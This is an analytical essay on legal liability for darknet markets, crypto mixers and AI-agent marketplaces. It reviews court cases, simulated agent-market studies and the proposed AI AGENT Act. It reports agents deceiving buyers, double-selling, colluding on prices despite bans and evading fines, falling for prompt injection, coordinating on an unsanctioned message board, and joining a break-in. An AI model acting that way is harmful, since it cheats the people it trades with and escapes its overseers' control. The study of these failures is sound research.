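In *United States of America v. Ulbricht* (2017), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld the convictions and the sentence. Ulbricht had challenged the searches, the fairness of the trial and the length of the sentence, but not whether the evidence was sufficient to convict him, so the court did not examine the comparison with eBay. Forrest's answer to that comparison is one trial judge's opinion, which other courts may follow but don't have to.

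President Trump granted Ulbricht a full and unconditional pardon on January 21, 2025, after more than 11 years in custody. The pardon ended his punishment but did not reverse the court rulings or change the statutes, so someone who opened the same market tomorrow could face the same charges. In 2025, the appeals court still cited *United States v. Ulbricht* (2017) on what a judge may consider at sentencing.

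### Germany's crime of running a criminal marketplace

American prosecutors had to tie Ulbricht to drug sales and hacking, but Germany has made running such a market a crime in itself. Section 127 of its Criminal Code, in force since October 1, 2021, punishes anyone who operates an online trading platform whose purpose is to enable or promote certain crimes, including drug and weapons trafficking and dealing in stolen data. The usual maximum is five years in prison, rising to ten if the operator acts commercially or as part of a gang. The law defines a platform as any virtual infrastructure on which people can offer or exchange goods, services or content, which is broad enough to include an agent marketplace.

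Zöller (2021), in *Criminal liability for the operation of criminal trading platforms on the internet*, argues that section 127 is poorly drafted and filled no gap in the law. The case of Wall Street Market, a darknet site with about 5,400 sellers, gives this some support, because German police had already shut it down and arrested its operators in 2019. The new offence does make prosecution easier, since prosecutors don't have to prove that the operator took part in a particular sale.

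*Germany* (Wahl, 2021) explains that the government's draft would also have punished anyone who knowingly provided servers for such a platform. Parliament dropped that part, so a hosting company is liable only under the ordinary rules on helping someone commit a crime.

Liability then depends on the platform's purpose. Eisele, one of the experts who advised the German parliament on the bill, supported excluding platforms that users misuse only in individual cases. Rückert, another expert, proposed judging a platform's purpose by its design and presentation. This would give a court evidence beyond the operator's own account, which matters because almost any operator can ban illegal goods in its terms of service.

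Suppose an agent marketplace for data has 10,000 listings, and 300 of them offer stolen passwords. If the operator removes these when it finds them, criminals are misusing a lawful market and section 127 does not apply. That would change if the operator created a category called "fresh logins" and advised sellers how to word their listings to avoid attention. The operator's choices matter more than the number of illegal listings, though an operator that earned most of its fees from stolen passwords and changed nothing would struggle to name another purpose for the market.

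Software can make this evidence harder to interpret. If the marketplace creates categories automatically from what agents buy, a category such as "fresh logins" could appear without anyone choosing it. A prosecutor would then have to show when the staff first noticed the category and what they did next.

### A mixer that nobody can switch off

Payments on the Ethereum blockchain are public, so anyone who knows a colleague's wallet address can see what she receives and where she sends it. Tornado Cash, which launched in 2019, is a mixer, a service that hides this trail. A user deposits a fixed amount, such as 10 ether, in a pool with other people's identical deposits and keeps a secret code. Later she uses the code to withdraw 10 ether to a new address. A cryptographic proof shows that the code matches one of the deposits without revealing which one.

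The pools are smart contracts, programs that run on the Ethereum blockchain. In 2020 the founders gave up the power to alter them, so the pools will work for as long as Ethereum does. Both thieves and people who wanted privacy used them. In August 2022 OFAC, the US sanctions office, sanctioned Tornado Cash, partly because North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen money. This barred Americans from using the pools at all.

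Six users sued, and in November 2024 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for them in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. The main sanctions statute lets the government block property in which a foreign person has an interest. The court held that the unchangeable pools are nobody's property, because no one can own them, control them or keep others out. OFAC lifted all its sanctions on Tornado Cash in March 2025, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court*. The following month a trial court in Texas declared the sanctions unlawful and barred OFAC from enforcing them.

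The appeals court in *Van Loon* acknowledged that its ruling leaves a gap and said that Congress, not judges, should fill it. The gap is limited, because a contract that someone can still update may count as property, and the government can still sanction the hackers. The court did not decide whether the people who built the pools committed a crime.

### Roman Storm's split verdict

The verdict form in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *United States of America v. Roman Storm* (2025) lists the three counts Storm's jury had to decide: conspiracy to launder money, to operate an unlicensed money transmitting business, and to violate US sanctions law. Prosecutors concentrated on the website through which most people used Tornado Cash, which the founders still ran and could change after giving up control of the pools. Storm's lawyers replied that he had never held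 users' money and could not have stopped a thief who used the pools directly.

Before the trial, Judge Katherine Polk Failla ruled that under the criminal statute a business can transmit money without controlling it. Prosecutors also dropped the claim that Storm had failed to register the business. They relied instead on a part of the statute that covers transmitting money known to come from crime, so the charge was less about paperwork than the offence's name suggests.

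In August 2025 the jury convicted Storm on the money transmitting count and could not agree on the other two. He asked Failla to acquit him on all three, arguing that the evidence was legally insufficient, and in 2026 prosecutors asked to retry him on the two undecided counts. At a hearing that April, the two sides' lawyers disagreed about what running the website amounted to. Protos' *Judge can’t decide if Roman Storm should be acquitted* reported that Amanda Tuminelli, who leads the DeFi Education Fund, a decentralised finance advocacy group, complained of "misrepresentations about how a UI functions", referring to the user interface, in this case the website. Her group had already warned the court that upholding the conviction would give the government "unlimited power to prosecute any software developer" whose code someone else misuses.

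That warning is too broad, because the count requires knowledge that the money came from crime, and most developers don't run a payment website or know of particular thefts. But it is partly right about developers who do learn of thefts. If a court treats maintaining a website as transmitting money, a programmer who reads in the news that thieves use her site may have to add screening or shut it down.

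On August 25, 2026, Failla postponed the retrial to April 26, 2027, because she had not yet ruled on the request for acquittal, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026). The count on which the jury convicted Storm carries up to five years in prison, according to the DeFi Education Fund.

A Dutch court was less sympathetic to the claim that nobody could stop the pools. In May 2024 it convicted Alexey Pertsev, another of the founders, of money laundering and sentenced him to five years and four months in prison. It reasoned that Tornado Cash worked as its founders had designed it, so they were responsible for building something they could not control. Pertsev appealed.

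The law is clearer for a mixer that takes custody of its users' money. Roman Sterlingov ran Bitcoin Fog, which took in customers' bitcoin and paid out other coins in return. A federal appeals court upheld his conviction in September 2026, ruling on where the trial took place and whether the evidence linking him to the service was reliable (Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*).

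### Ooki DAO and the people who vote

Some protocols can still change, but only by a vote among people who hold a particular token, a group called a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO). The company bZeroX ran a protocol for trading crypto with borrowed money without registering it with the CFTC, the US futures regulator. In 2021 it handed control to the group later known as Ooki DAO. One founder had told token holders that the transfer would help protect the project from regulators.

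In 2022 the CFTC fined the company and its founders $250,000 and sued the DAO, which it treated as an unincorporated association whose members were the token holders who had voted. The DAO had no address, so the agency delivered the lawsuit through the help chat box on the DAO's website and a post in its online forum. A federal judge in California accepted this form of delivery and agreed that the DAO could be sued as an association. Nobody came to court to defend it, and in June 2023 the judge ordered the DAO to pay $643,542 and shut down its website.

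No one defended the case, so the judge heard less argument about the CFTC's theory than he would have in a contested trial. The order was also against the association and did not require any individual voter to pay. But in a separate lawsuit over a $55 million theft from the same protocol, another California court allowed the victims to argue that token holders were partners, who can be personally liable for a partnership's debts.

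One CFTC commissioner objected that the agency's definition of membership punishes people for taking part in governance. Someone who votes to add a fraud check becomes a member, while a larger token holder who never votes does not. Agents would make membership harder to judge, because a user who lets an agent manage her tokens and vote with them could become a member of an association she has never heard of. A court would probably attribute the agent's votes to her, as contract law attributes an agent's purchases to its principal.

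### Uniswap and scam tokens

Uniswap is a protocol for exchanging crypto tokens, and anyone can use it to start a market in a new one. A group of people bought tokens there that turned out to be scams. They couldn't identify the issuers, so they sued the company that developed Uniswap, its founder and several of its investors. The case, *Risley v. Uniswap*, also came before Failla, who dismissed it in August 2023.

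She found that the basic smart contracts worked as intended and could carry lawful trades. The losses came from the scam tokens written by other people. She compared holding Uniswap's developers liable to holding the developer of a self-driving car liable for a passenger who used it to rob a bank. In February 2025 the Second Circuit upheld the dismissal of the federal securities claims but sent the state-law claims back to her. She dismissed those too in March 2026.

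The investors in *Risley* had stressed that the company ran the website most people used to reach Uniswap, and Storm's prosecutors made the same point about Tornado Cash. The results differed partly because different laws applied. The investors needed to show that securities and consumer law covered their losses, and they did not show that the developers had joined in any particular fraud. Storm's prosecutors had to prove to a jury that he knowingly agreed to transmit criminals' money. A developer can therefore owe the victims of a fraud nothing and still risk prosecution if there is evidence that he knew whose money was passing through the protocol.

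### Protection for developers who hold no money

The GENIUS Act, a US law that Trump signed in July 2025, regulates companies that issue digital dollars. Its rules for digital asset service providers do not apply to people merely because they develop a blockchain protocol, or software that leaves users in control of their own money. This exclusion only limits who counts as a service provider under that Act, so it is not a defence against charges such as Storm's.

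The CLARITY Act, which the House of Representatives passed in July 2025 by 294 votes to 134, would do more. Under the House version, developers who cannot control users' transactions would not be money transmitters simply because they write or publish software. A bipartisan bill to protect developers from criminal prosecution followed in February 2026. Congress was still considering both bills when Failla heard Storm's request for acquittal in April.

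The Justice Department has also promised restraint. In August 2025 a senior official said that writing code "without ill intent" was not a crime, and that the department would not bring new charges like Storm's over software that is truly decentralised and gives no third party custody of users' assets. Prosecutors can abandon this policy more easily than Congress can repeal a statute, and the policy did not stop them from seeking to retry Storm.

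### The steward and the hosted relay

The courts in these cases considered purpose, control over users, custody of money, profit and the ability to change the system. The table applies these factors to the steward of an agent protocol and to the operator of a hosted relay, which passes messages between agents.

| Test | A case where it mattered | Protocol steward | Operator of a hosted relay |
|---|---|---|---|
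| Purpose | Ulbricht designed Silk Road for drug sales | Lawful, if agents use the protocol for ordinary trade | Lawful, unless it designs the service for criminals |
| Control over users | Ulbricht set rules for sellers and could expel them | None, unless it also certifies or lists agents | Can suspend an account or block a message |
| Custody of money | Bitcoin Fog held its customers' coins | None | None, unless it also offers escrow |
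| Profit | Ulbricht took a commission on each sale | Usually membership fees, whatever agents trade | Usage fees or a share of each sale |
| Ability to change the system | No one could alter the pools in *Van Loon* | Can change the next version of the rules | Can change its servers at any time |

A steward that only publishes a specification is in a stronger position than Uniswap's developers, who also ran a website. The steward can't expel criminals who use the protocol, and it has no conversations with them that a prosecutor could use to show an agreement. Changing the next version would do little to stop fraudsters, since they can keep using the old one.

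A steward may face a greater risk from a claim that its own rules were careless. In *Snyder v. American Association of Blood Banks* (1996), the New Jersey Supreme Court upheld a verdict against a trade association that set standards for blood banks. A patient had contracted HIV from a transfusion in 1984. The association had not recommended a test that could have screened out some infected donors, although evidence of the danger was growing. It inspected and accredited blood banks, which relied on its standards, but it never handled the blood itself.

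Courts in other states have often refused to hold standard-setters liable, especially those that cannot force anyone to comply. *Snyder* would be a better precedent against a steward that certifies agents than against one that posts a free document. Suppose a steward awards a "verified" mark to agents that pass its tests, and learns in March that a flaw lets anyone forge the mark. If it keeps issuing the mark until June without warning anyone, buyers who lost money in those months could argue that they relied on the mark. Many courts would still hesitate, because they are less willing to award damages for negligence when the loss is purely financial.

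The relay operator can do much more about its users. Suppose 10,000 agents use a relay, and a security researcher tells the operator that 40 of them are selling stolen card numbers. The operator did not design the relay for this, so Ulbricht's case and section 127 are a weak basis for a case against it. If it treats the 40 like everyone else, it can also cite *Taamneh*, in which Twitter won although it knew that terrorists used its site. Its legal risk grows if it gives them special help, such as moving them to a private server for a higher fee.

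An operator faces more legal risk if it carries payments as well as messages. Two founders of Samourai Wallet, a bitcoin service, ran a server that coordinated the mixing of users' coins but never held the coins. Both pleaded guilty in 2025 to conspiring to run a business that transmitted criminal proceeds, and a judge sentenced them to prison that November. Their pleas meant that no jury decided whether running a server that never holds the coins counts as transmitting money. An operator that relays payments for the 40 card sellers after the researcher's warning would have good reason to worry that a court would treat it as transmitting money.

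The operator might try to protect itself from liability by giving up control. It could encrypt messages so that it can't read them, or move its matching software to a blockchain and destroy the keys needed to change it. Encryption has good uses, such as hiding a buyer's spending limit from rivals, and the operator can still suspend an account after a complaint. Destroying the keys removes that power, and if the law then protects the operator completely, other operators have a reason to do the same.

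*Van Loon* gives some support to this strategy, but only against sanctions on the software itself. The Dutch court judged the founders of Tornado Cash by their decision to build something they could not control. A court that took the same approach to the relay would ask what the operator knew when it destroyed the keys. Destroying them before launch, to assure traders that nobody could tamper with their offers, is easier to defend than destroying them a week after the researcher's warning.

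## Simulated agent markets and what an operator can detect

Monitoring for harm demands more of a relay operator than responding to a report, because the operator has to find the harm itself. When a researcher reports 40 accounts that sell stolen card numbers, the operator already knows where to look. Researchers have begun to measure how much harm an operator could detect from an agent market's records. They mostly use simulations, in which they know what each buyer wanted and what each seller really had, so they can compare the truth with what an operator would see.

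### Agents that take the first offer

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built by Microsoft researchers, in which customers' agents order meals or hire contractors from businesses' agents. A customer's agent searches for businesses, asks about prices and extras such as parking, receives offers and pays for one. The researchers ran each experiment five times, with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses.

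Every model tested favoured the first offer it received. Depending on the model and the type of business, agents chose that offer 60% to 100% of the time and rarely chose the third. A business therefore gains more by answering quickly than by charging less. The customer sees an acceptable meal at an acceptable price and has no reason to complain. An operator that records when each offer arrives and which one wins could find the pattern after a few hundred purchases. Without accusing anyone of wrongdoing, it could then hold all offers for ten seconds and deliver them together.

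The researchers also had businesses lie in their descriptions. Some claimed a place in the Michelin guide or invented reviews, some warned that rivals would give customers food poisoning, and some planted a prompt injection. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these tactics. GPT-4o and two small open models often sent every payment to the business with the prompt injection. These models date from 2025 or earlier and their makers have since released better ones, so the results are a poor guide to how often today's agents fail. But an open market admits weak agents too, and its operator has to plan for them. The operator can scan descriptions for text that imitates system instructions, much as ClawHub scans add-ons, but it would have to look up the restaurant to catch a false Michelin listing.

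### Sales that look complete

Newer models still cause harm when they act as sellers. *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) simulated a second-hand market in which 100 agents bought and sold for 30 days. It then ran the market for another week with the model being tested in control of 20 of the agents. It tested five models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, in 45 such runs. The standard instructions told agents to list only items they owned and to describe them truthfully.

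Even so, sellers running on each of the five models tried to promise one item to several buyers. Sales targets and deadlines raised the number of these attempts from 71 to 107, although nobody had told the agents to break any rules.

In other runs, the researchers did tell the tested agents to cheat. The share of agreed sales that went through with a missing item or an overstated condition rose from 15.4% to 33.4%. The increase depended heavily on the model. GPT-5.4's share rose from 13.9% to 55.5%, but GPT-5.5's rose only from 13.1% to 16.2%. The share of agreed sales that the platform recorded as complete barely changed, from 86% to 83%. An operator watching only this figure would have noticed almost nothing, because the platform counts a sale as complete once both agents confirm it, whether or not the buyer has received the right item.

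A real operator could catch the double promises by comparing each seller's accepted offers with its stated stock. Overstated condition is much harder to catch. Wang and colleagues could check it because the simulation recorded the true condition of every item, but a real marketplace would need complaints or inspections to learn that a tablet's screen is scratched. When the researchers assumed that buyers who inspected an item would refuse a missing or misdescribed one, the completion rate was 70% under ordinary instructions and 56% under instructions to cheat.

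### Bad deals that nobody notices

People can lose money in an agent market without anyone cheating. In December 2025, Anthropic had Claude agents buy and sell real belongings for 69 of its employees, each with a $100 budget. According to Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), the agents made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, without asking the employees for approval. The employees then exchanged the goods.

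Anthropic also ran the market three more times without requiring anyone to hand anything over. In two of these runs, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more on average as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. In one run, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, and in another, Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Yet participants rated the two models' deals as almost equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale.

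This was a small experiment among colleagues, and newer models have since replaced Opus 4.5, so the price gap may be different today. The lack of complaints is a bigger problem for regulators because the operator would have to find these losses itself, as with the café owner's coffee beans. Anthropic could measure them because it had assigned the models and sold the same items several times. An ordinary marketplace sells an item like the broken bike only once and may not know which model each agent uses.

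Making agents disclose their models would help the operator but could distort the market. *Diagon* (Liu, Shang and Jin, 2026) describes a simulated labour market in which 25 agents running on five models hired one another for work such as coding and data analysis. The simulation ran for 24 rounds with ten random starts. When agents could see which model family they were dealing with, trade between families fell sharply, and the quality of work and the agents' wealth did not improve as hoped. An operator could avoid this by collecting the information without showing it to traders.

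In Diagon, the buyer's agent had to pay half the agreed price, and decided whether to pay the rest after looking at the result. These agents underpaid for 14% of the objectively adequate work. Liu and colleagues knew which work was adequate because the tasks came from standard tests that they could score. An operator would see only the reduced payment, and could not tell whether the work was bad or the buyer's agent had misjudged good work. Most of the agents ran on small, cheap models, and stronger models may judge work better.

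### Sellers that keep prices high

Collusion can leave clearer traces in an operator's records. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) describes an experiment in which Fish and colleagues had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing sellers over 300 rounds. The agents could communicate only through their prices and nobody told them to collude, but they soon charged above the competitive level, and some charged more than a monopolist would.

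Garra repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and found a weaker effect that depended on the wording of the instructions. Prices ended above the competitive level in 76% of 21 runs when the instructions stressed protecting profits, and in 29% when the instructions mentioned that a lower price can sell more.

Sellers can also divide a market between them. Lin and colleagues (2024) ran a Cournot market, in which sellers choose how much to produce and the total determines the price. It had two language-model sellers and two products, and each seller could make one of the products more cheaply. In all ten runs they reported for that set-up, each seller came to dominate the product it could make more cheaply.

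*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of market to compare ways of preventing collusion. Three models (GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash) were each paired with themselves and with the others, and the market was run 90 times under each of three sets of rules. Under the first, agents had no rule against collusion. Under the second, their instructions banned it. Under the third, software monitored quantities and market shares, and could warn a seller, impose fines that could reach or exceed a full round's profit, and finally suspend the seller.

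| Rules | Runs with severe market division | Runs with strong or severe market division | Average severity, from 0 to 4 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 50.0% | 71.1% | 3.1 |
| Ban in the agents' instructions | 44.4% | 68.9% | 3.0 |
| Monitoring, fines and suspensions | 5.6% | 24.4% | 1.8 |

The written ban made little difference, and GPT-5 Mini divided the market more with the ban than without it. Enforcement worked much better, but the software had to act in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 427 fines and 12 suspensions.

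The experiment probably overstates how well a real operator could police collusion. The researchers measured collusion by how concentrated each product's sales were and how far each seller specialised, and the software used the same signs to decide whom to fine. Agents may therefore have learned to stay below the thresholds for a fine without competing any harder. A seller may also specialise simply because it makes one product more cheaply. The researchers could allow for this because they had set the sellers' costs and could calculate what competing sellers would produce. A real operator doesn't know those costs, so it could easily fine an honest seller.

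Bringing in more sellers may be a safer remedy. In Garra's tests, adding a competitor reduced prices most, followed by simulated damages and then a warning in the instructions. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that two patient agents settled on prices about 22% above the competitive level, but that collusion weakened with four or more sellers. An operator that makes joining slow and expensive for new sellers, perhaps to keep out fraudsters, may therefore make collusion easier for existing ones.

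### High prices without a cartel

High prices don't prove that sellers are colluding. In a cartel, a seller that cuts its price must expect the others to punish it, for example with a price war. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested for this by copying a running market, forcing one agent in the copy to cut its price for one round, and comparing its rival's behaviour in the copy and the original. Of the nine models prompted to set prices, only one punished the cut. When the others charged high prices, they mostly did so out of fixed habit. Some priced differently when the researchers changed only the unit of currency.

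Buyers overpay in both cases, but the remedies differ. A fine might break up a cartel, whereas an agent's bad habit has to be corrected by its provider. A marketplace can't copy another company's agent to run this test, but it could ask the provider to run it. Reading the agent's written reasoning is a poor substitute. Lee and Park (2026) compared nine models in *Faithful yet Collusive* and concluded that it is not a sufficient safeguard on its own.

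### What each party can see

Most of these problems show up only when someone compares many trades or checks the goods.

| Problem | Evidence that would reveal it | Who could have that evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Agents take the first offer | When offers arrive and which ones win, over many purchases | The marketplace, or an agent provider for its own agents |
| A seller promises one item twice | All the seller's accepted offers, next to its stock | The marketplace and the seller's agent provider |
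| A buyer underpays for good work | An independent check of the work | Whoever pays for the check |
| A weaker agent gets worse prices | Prices of similar goods and the model behind each agent | The marketplace, if agents disclose their models |
| Sellers divide a market | Each seller's sales of each product over time | The marketplace |
| Sellers punish price cuts | How rivals react when one seller cuts its price | The marketplace for past cuts, and agent providers through tests |

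A principal sees only its own trades, so it could discover few of these problems alone. A protocol steward sees no trades. Some harm is visible only in the channel that agents share. In 2026, for example, the evaluation group METR found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents had coordinated over an unsanctioned message board.

Even if agents encrypt their messages, an operator can still record quantities and market shares when sales go through its system, and the software in the Cournot experiment used only those data. But an operator that can't read offers might not notice that a seller had promised the same thing to two buyers until both had paid, and it would miss a prompt injection in a private message. If two agents meet on a marketplace but negotiate and pay elsewhere, the operator sees only the introduction. Sellers can also avoid detection by dividing customers across several marketplaces,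 much as match-fixers spread bets across bookmakers.

### Privacy and the power of one firm

An operator that reads negotiations to look for fraud also learns what buyers are willing to pay. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) had an agent shop for headphones on behalf of a consumer, such as a graduate student or a consultant who often flies. The agent had a description of the consumer but no budget. Another model then read the conversation and estimated the most the consumer would pay.

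The researchers designed the descriptions to suggest limits between $50 and $500. For each $100 increase in the limit, the estimate rose by $100 on average, though a typical estimate was wrong by about $48. In a second version, the agent had a secret dollar budget instead of a description, and the estimate rose by only $21 for each extra $100. The two versions covered 720 conversations in total. Deleting the consumer's job and lifestyle from the transcripts did little to hide the limit, because the agent's questions and choices still revealed it.

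A marketplace that stores these conversations could sell the estimates to sellers or use them in its own selling agent. The largest marketplace would be best at detecting collusion because it sees the most trades, but it could also do the most damage with what it learns. Requiring every marketplace to send its records to one central monitor would create the same danger. Bookmakers reduce this risk by keeping their own records and sharing alerts about suspicious bets. Agent marketplaces could do the same, although an alert is useful only if somebody has already noticed part of the pattern.

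Deposits can deter some fraud without anyone reading the agents' messages. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) let sellers back a claim about quality with a deposit. A buyer who found the claim false could pay a fixed fee to challenge it and collect the deposit. Sellers deceived buyers less under this system than under one that relied only on ratings. The agents ran on GPT-4o, which has since been replaced.

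Suppose a seller asks $100 for a chair it describes as solid oak, but the chair is chipboard and cost the seller $30. The seller makes $70 by lying. If it has put down an $80 deposit and forfeits it after the buyer challenges the claim, it loses $10 instead. The operator has to hold the deposit and get someone to examine the chair, but it doesn't have to watch every sale. A deposit doesn't protect a buyer who overpays for a chair that really is oak, because the seller hasn't lied.

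## The AI AGENT Act and other proposals for assigning responsibility

A seller's deposit can pay for a false claim about a chair, but it doesn't cover an agent that ignores its own user's instructions. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, addressed such agents in a draft bill he released on June 29, 2026. On July 21 he introduced it as S. 5051, the AI AGENT Act, in a larger package described in *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026). The bill, which is mainly about competition, would require the largest online platforms to admit outside agents, and in return the agents would have to serve their users loyally.

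### Which platforms and which agents

The June draft of the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) covers consumer-facing platforms that had more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. These include services such as shops, social networks, personal finance services and AI services. Amazon is an obvious example. A marketplace where cafés buy coffee beans would almost certainly be too small.

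A covered platform would have to provide an interface through which an agent can shop, post or change account settings on the same terms as its user. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine describes much the same scheme in the bill as introduced and calls the interface a separate "door" for agents. The firm notes that the bill does not address agents that control a user's browser and appear to the platform as the user.

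*A Framework for America's AI Future*, from the office of Senator Mark Warner, argues that an agent with access to someone's email and credit cards must behave in a "fiduciary-like manner", roughly as a lawyer must towards a client. The draft divides this obligation into several duties, which the table illustrates with invented or earlier examples.

| Duty of the agent | Example of a likely breach |
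|---|---|
| Protect the user's data and use it only for the task | The provider sells the user's shopping history to advertisers |
| Do not profit at the user's expense | The agent pays $450 instead of $425 because its provider has a deal with the dearer seller |
| Follow the user's directions and reasonable expectations | The agent pays $1,300 for tickets when the limit was $1,000 |
| Avoid reasonably foreseeable harm | The agent sends a deposit to a seller after the platform has warned of fraud |
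| Act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person | The agent books flights without checking the dates |
| Keep real-time records and show them to the user on request | The provider cannot show when the agent accepted an offer |
| Hand work to another company's agent only with the user's express permission | A general assistant passes the ticket order to a specialist without asking |

These duties protect only the agent's own user. If the wedding couple's agent hired chairs through a covered platform, that agent would owe the couple a duty of loyalty, but the hire company's agent would owe them no duties under the bill.

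Like Moltbook's first terms, the draft also places the duties on the agent itself, which nobody can sue. It separately requires the agent provider to take reasonable measures to make its agents comply, and makes the provider responsible for a "pattern or practice" of violations. A provider with reasonable safeguards might therefore face no consequences for one bad booking. But a provider could not use its terms of service to remove the duties, as the makers of early agent devices tried to do with disclaimers.

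Even with good records, it may be hard to judge whether an agent was loyal to its user. Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, points out that shoppers balance price and quality against ethics and status, and that an agent may have to guess how its user weighs them. If the agent picks a more expensive hotel, an honest mistake about what the user values may look the same as favouring a business partner.

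### Registration, certification and records

Providers would have to register with the FTC before their agents could use a platform's interface. The draft counts people who run an agent only for themselves as providers, so a hobbyist with an OpenClaw agent would have to register too. The FTC could let providers certify themselves at first, and the agency or an approved certification body would then have 180 days to evaluate the registration. A dishonest provider might have access for months before anyone examined its claims.

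Certification bodies would publish standards and assess agents periodically. A certified provider would be presumed to have complied with the duties, but the FTC or a complainant could rebut that presumption with evidence. No certification body could get most of its revenue from a single provider or platform. However, a body could still get all its revenue from five providers that each pay 20%, which would give it a reason not to upset any of them.

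The agent's records would help a user whose agent overspent, but the draft doesn't say how long a provider must keep them. It also gives sellers and marketplaces no right to see them. Goodman argues that nobody can yet reliably record why an agent acted, or trace a bad outcome to one agent among several. The draft requires only records of "actions taken on the user's behalf", which are much easier to produce.

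The FTC would enforce the law, and users could complain to it but would gain no new right to sue. A court can impose a penalty of more than $50,000 for each knowing violation of an FTC rule, and the draft would count each affected user as a separate violation. In theory, a provider that knowingly left a fault unfixed could owe more than $50 million if it affected 1,000 users. Goodman doubts that the agency is independent enough for this role, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) that the president may dismiss its commissioners. A president could press the FTC to reject a company he disliked, and that company's agents would then lose access to every covered platform.

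### Admitting agents while keeping out bad ones

A platform could refuse an agent if its provider was unregistered, the customer had withdrawn consent, or the agent "repeatedly facilitates fraudulent or malicious activity". It could also refuse an agent that failed the platform's privacy and security standards, but only if those standards were reasonably necessary to address a threat.

Suppose a prompt injection tricks a shopping agent into sending one customer's $600 to a fake shop. After a single incident, the platform could not yet refuse the agent access on the ground that it repeatedly facilitates fraud. It would have to show that the agent had failed a security standard, then report the refusal to the FTC, give the provider its reasons and allow it time to fix the problem (14 days in the draft). The platform could keep the agent out in the meantime. The provider could appeal to the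 FTC, which could restore access if it found the refusal arbitrary or unsupported.

This procedure resembles the hearing a stock exchange must give a member before disciplining it. It would protect honest providers from a platform that has its own shopping agent and would like fewer rivals. But it makes caution more burdensome, because the platform must justify every refusal but can admit a doubtful agent without filing anything. Davis Wright Tremaine adds that mandatory access might give attackers more ways into the platform. Payment processors already face a similar conflict over which merchants to keep.

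The bill would be safer for customers if it let a platform suspend an agent for a few days on reasonable suspicion and protected the platform from penalties for an honest mistake. The draft has no such general protection.

### Who pays when an agent exceeds its authority

Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks an agent to "book a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive room than expected. Suppose the room costs $1,100 a night, the user expected to pay about $300, and the booking is nonrefundable. Suppose also that the agent is registered and the platform has verified that it acts for this user.

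Each party has an argument for not paying. The user never agreed to such a price, the platform checked everything the law required, the hotel kept the room free, and the provider can blame the vague instruction. The bill would let the FTC judge the agent against the user's reasonable expectations, but as Davis Wright Tremaine observes, it doesn't divide the loss among the four parties. It also doesn't settle when an agent can legally bind its user. The FTC can ask a court to order refunds when a company breaks one of its rules, but the agency has little reason to take up a single hotel booking.

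The draft leaves some of this to a working group of nine federal agencies and departments. The group would propose ways to prevent harm to businesses and the government from agents that act "as a result of fraud, misuse, or genuine mistake". Its task does not include preventing harm to consumers or deciding who pays for losses. The draft sets a deadline for creating the group but none for its proposals.

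The bill is unlikely to pass soon. The U.S. Senate's record lists Warner as the only sponsor and the bill as still pending in the Senate Commerce Committee. The committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, blocked a different AI bill of Warner's in late September, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026). S. 5051 will lapse in early January 2027, when the current Congress ends, unless both chambers pass it first.

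### Making developers pay

Other members of Congress want AI companies to pay directly for harms. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, plans a bill that would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Recklessness generally means ignoring a known, serious risk, so the bill might cover a company that released an agent it knew could break into hospitals, but probably not one whose agent books an expensive hotel. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that a House Democrat has also drafted a bill to make it easier to sue developers.

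Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, went further at a Senate hearing on September 30 and urged Congress to make AI developers strictly liable. Victims would not have to prove carelessness, which is hard to do when the evidence is inside the developer's systems. The best objection is that a developer often can't control how others use its model. If a user removes the safeguards from a freely available model and gives it a bank account, strict liability for the developer would do little to make that user more careful.

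California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026 over the July break-in at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. About 700 OpenAI agents took part in the break-in. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, so it is suing the agents' developer rather than an intermediary that carried their messages.

### A registered person behind every agent

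In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) consider requiring every agent that makes contracts to be registered to an identified person or company that is legally accountable for everything it does. They compare this with company registration, which makes it possible to sue a company. The AI AGENT Act would register the agent's provider, whereas this scheme would also identify who is accountable for a particular agent. A buyer cheated by a false chair-hire company would at least know whom to sue.

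Hadfield and Koh themselves raise the best objection to the idea. The law rarely holds people responsible for what they could neither foresee nor prevent, and users are giving agents increasingly general instructions, such as "go make $1 million". If an agent with that instruction joined a price-fixing scheme, full accountability could ruin a user who had no idea it might do so. Holding users accountable only for foreseeable acts would leave some victims uncompensated.

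Registration also can't ensure that the accountable person is able to pay compensation, and a fraudster could pay someone poor to register as the owner. Registration would work better with insurance or a deposit, though either would make joining a market more expensive for honest newcomers.

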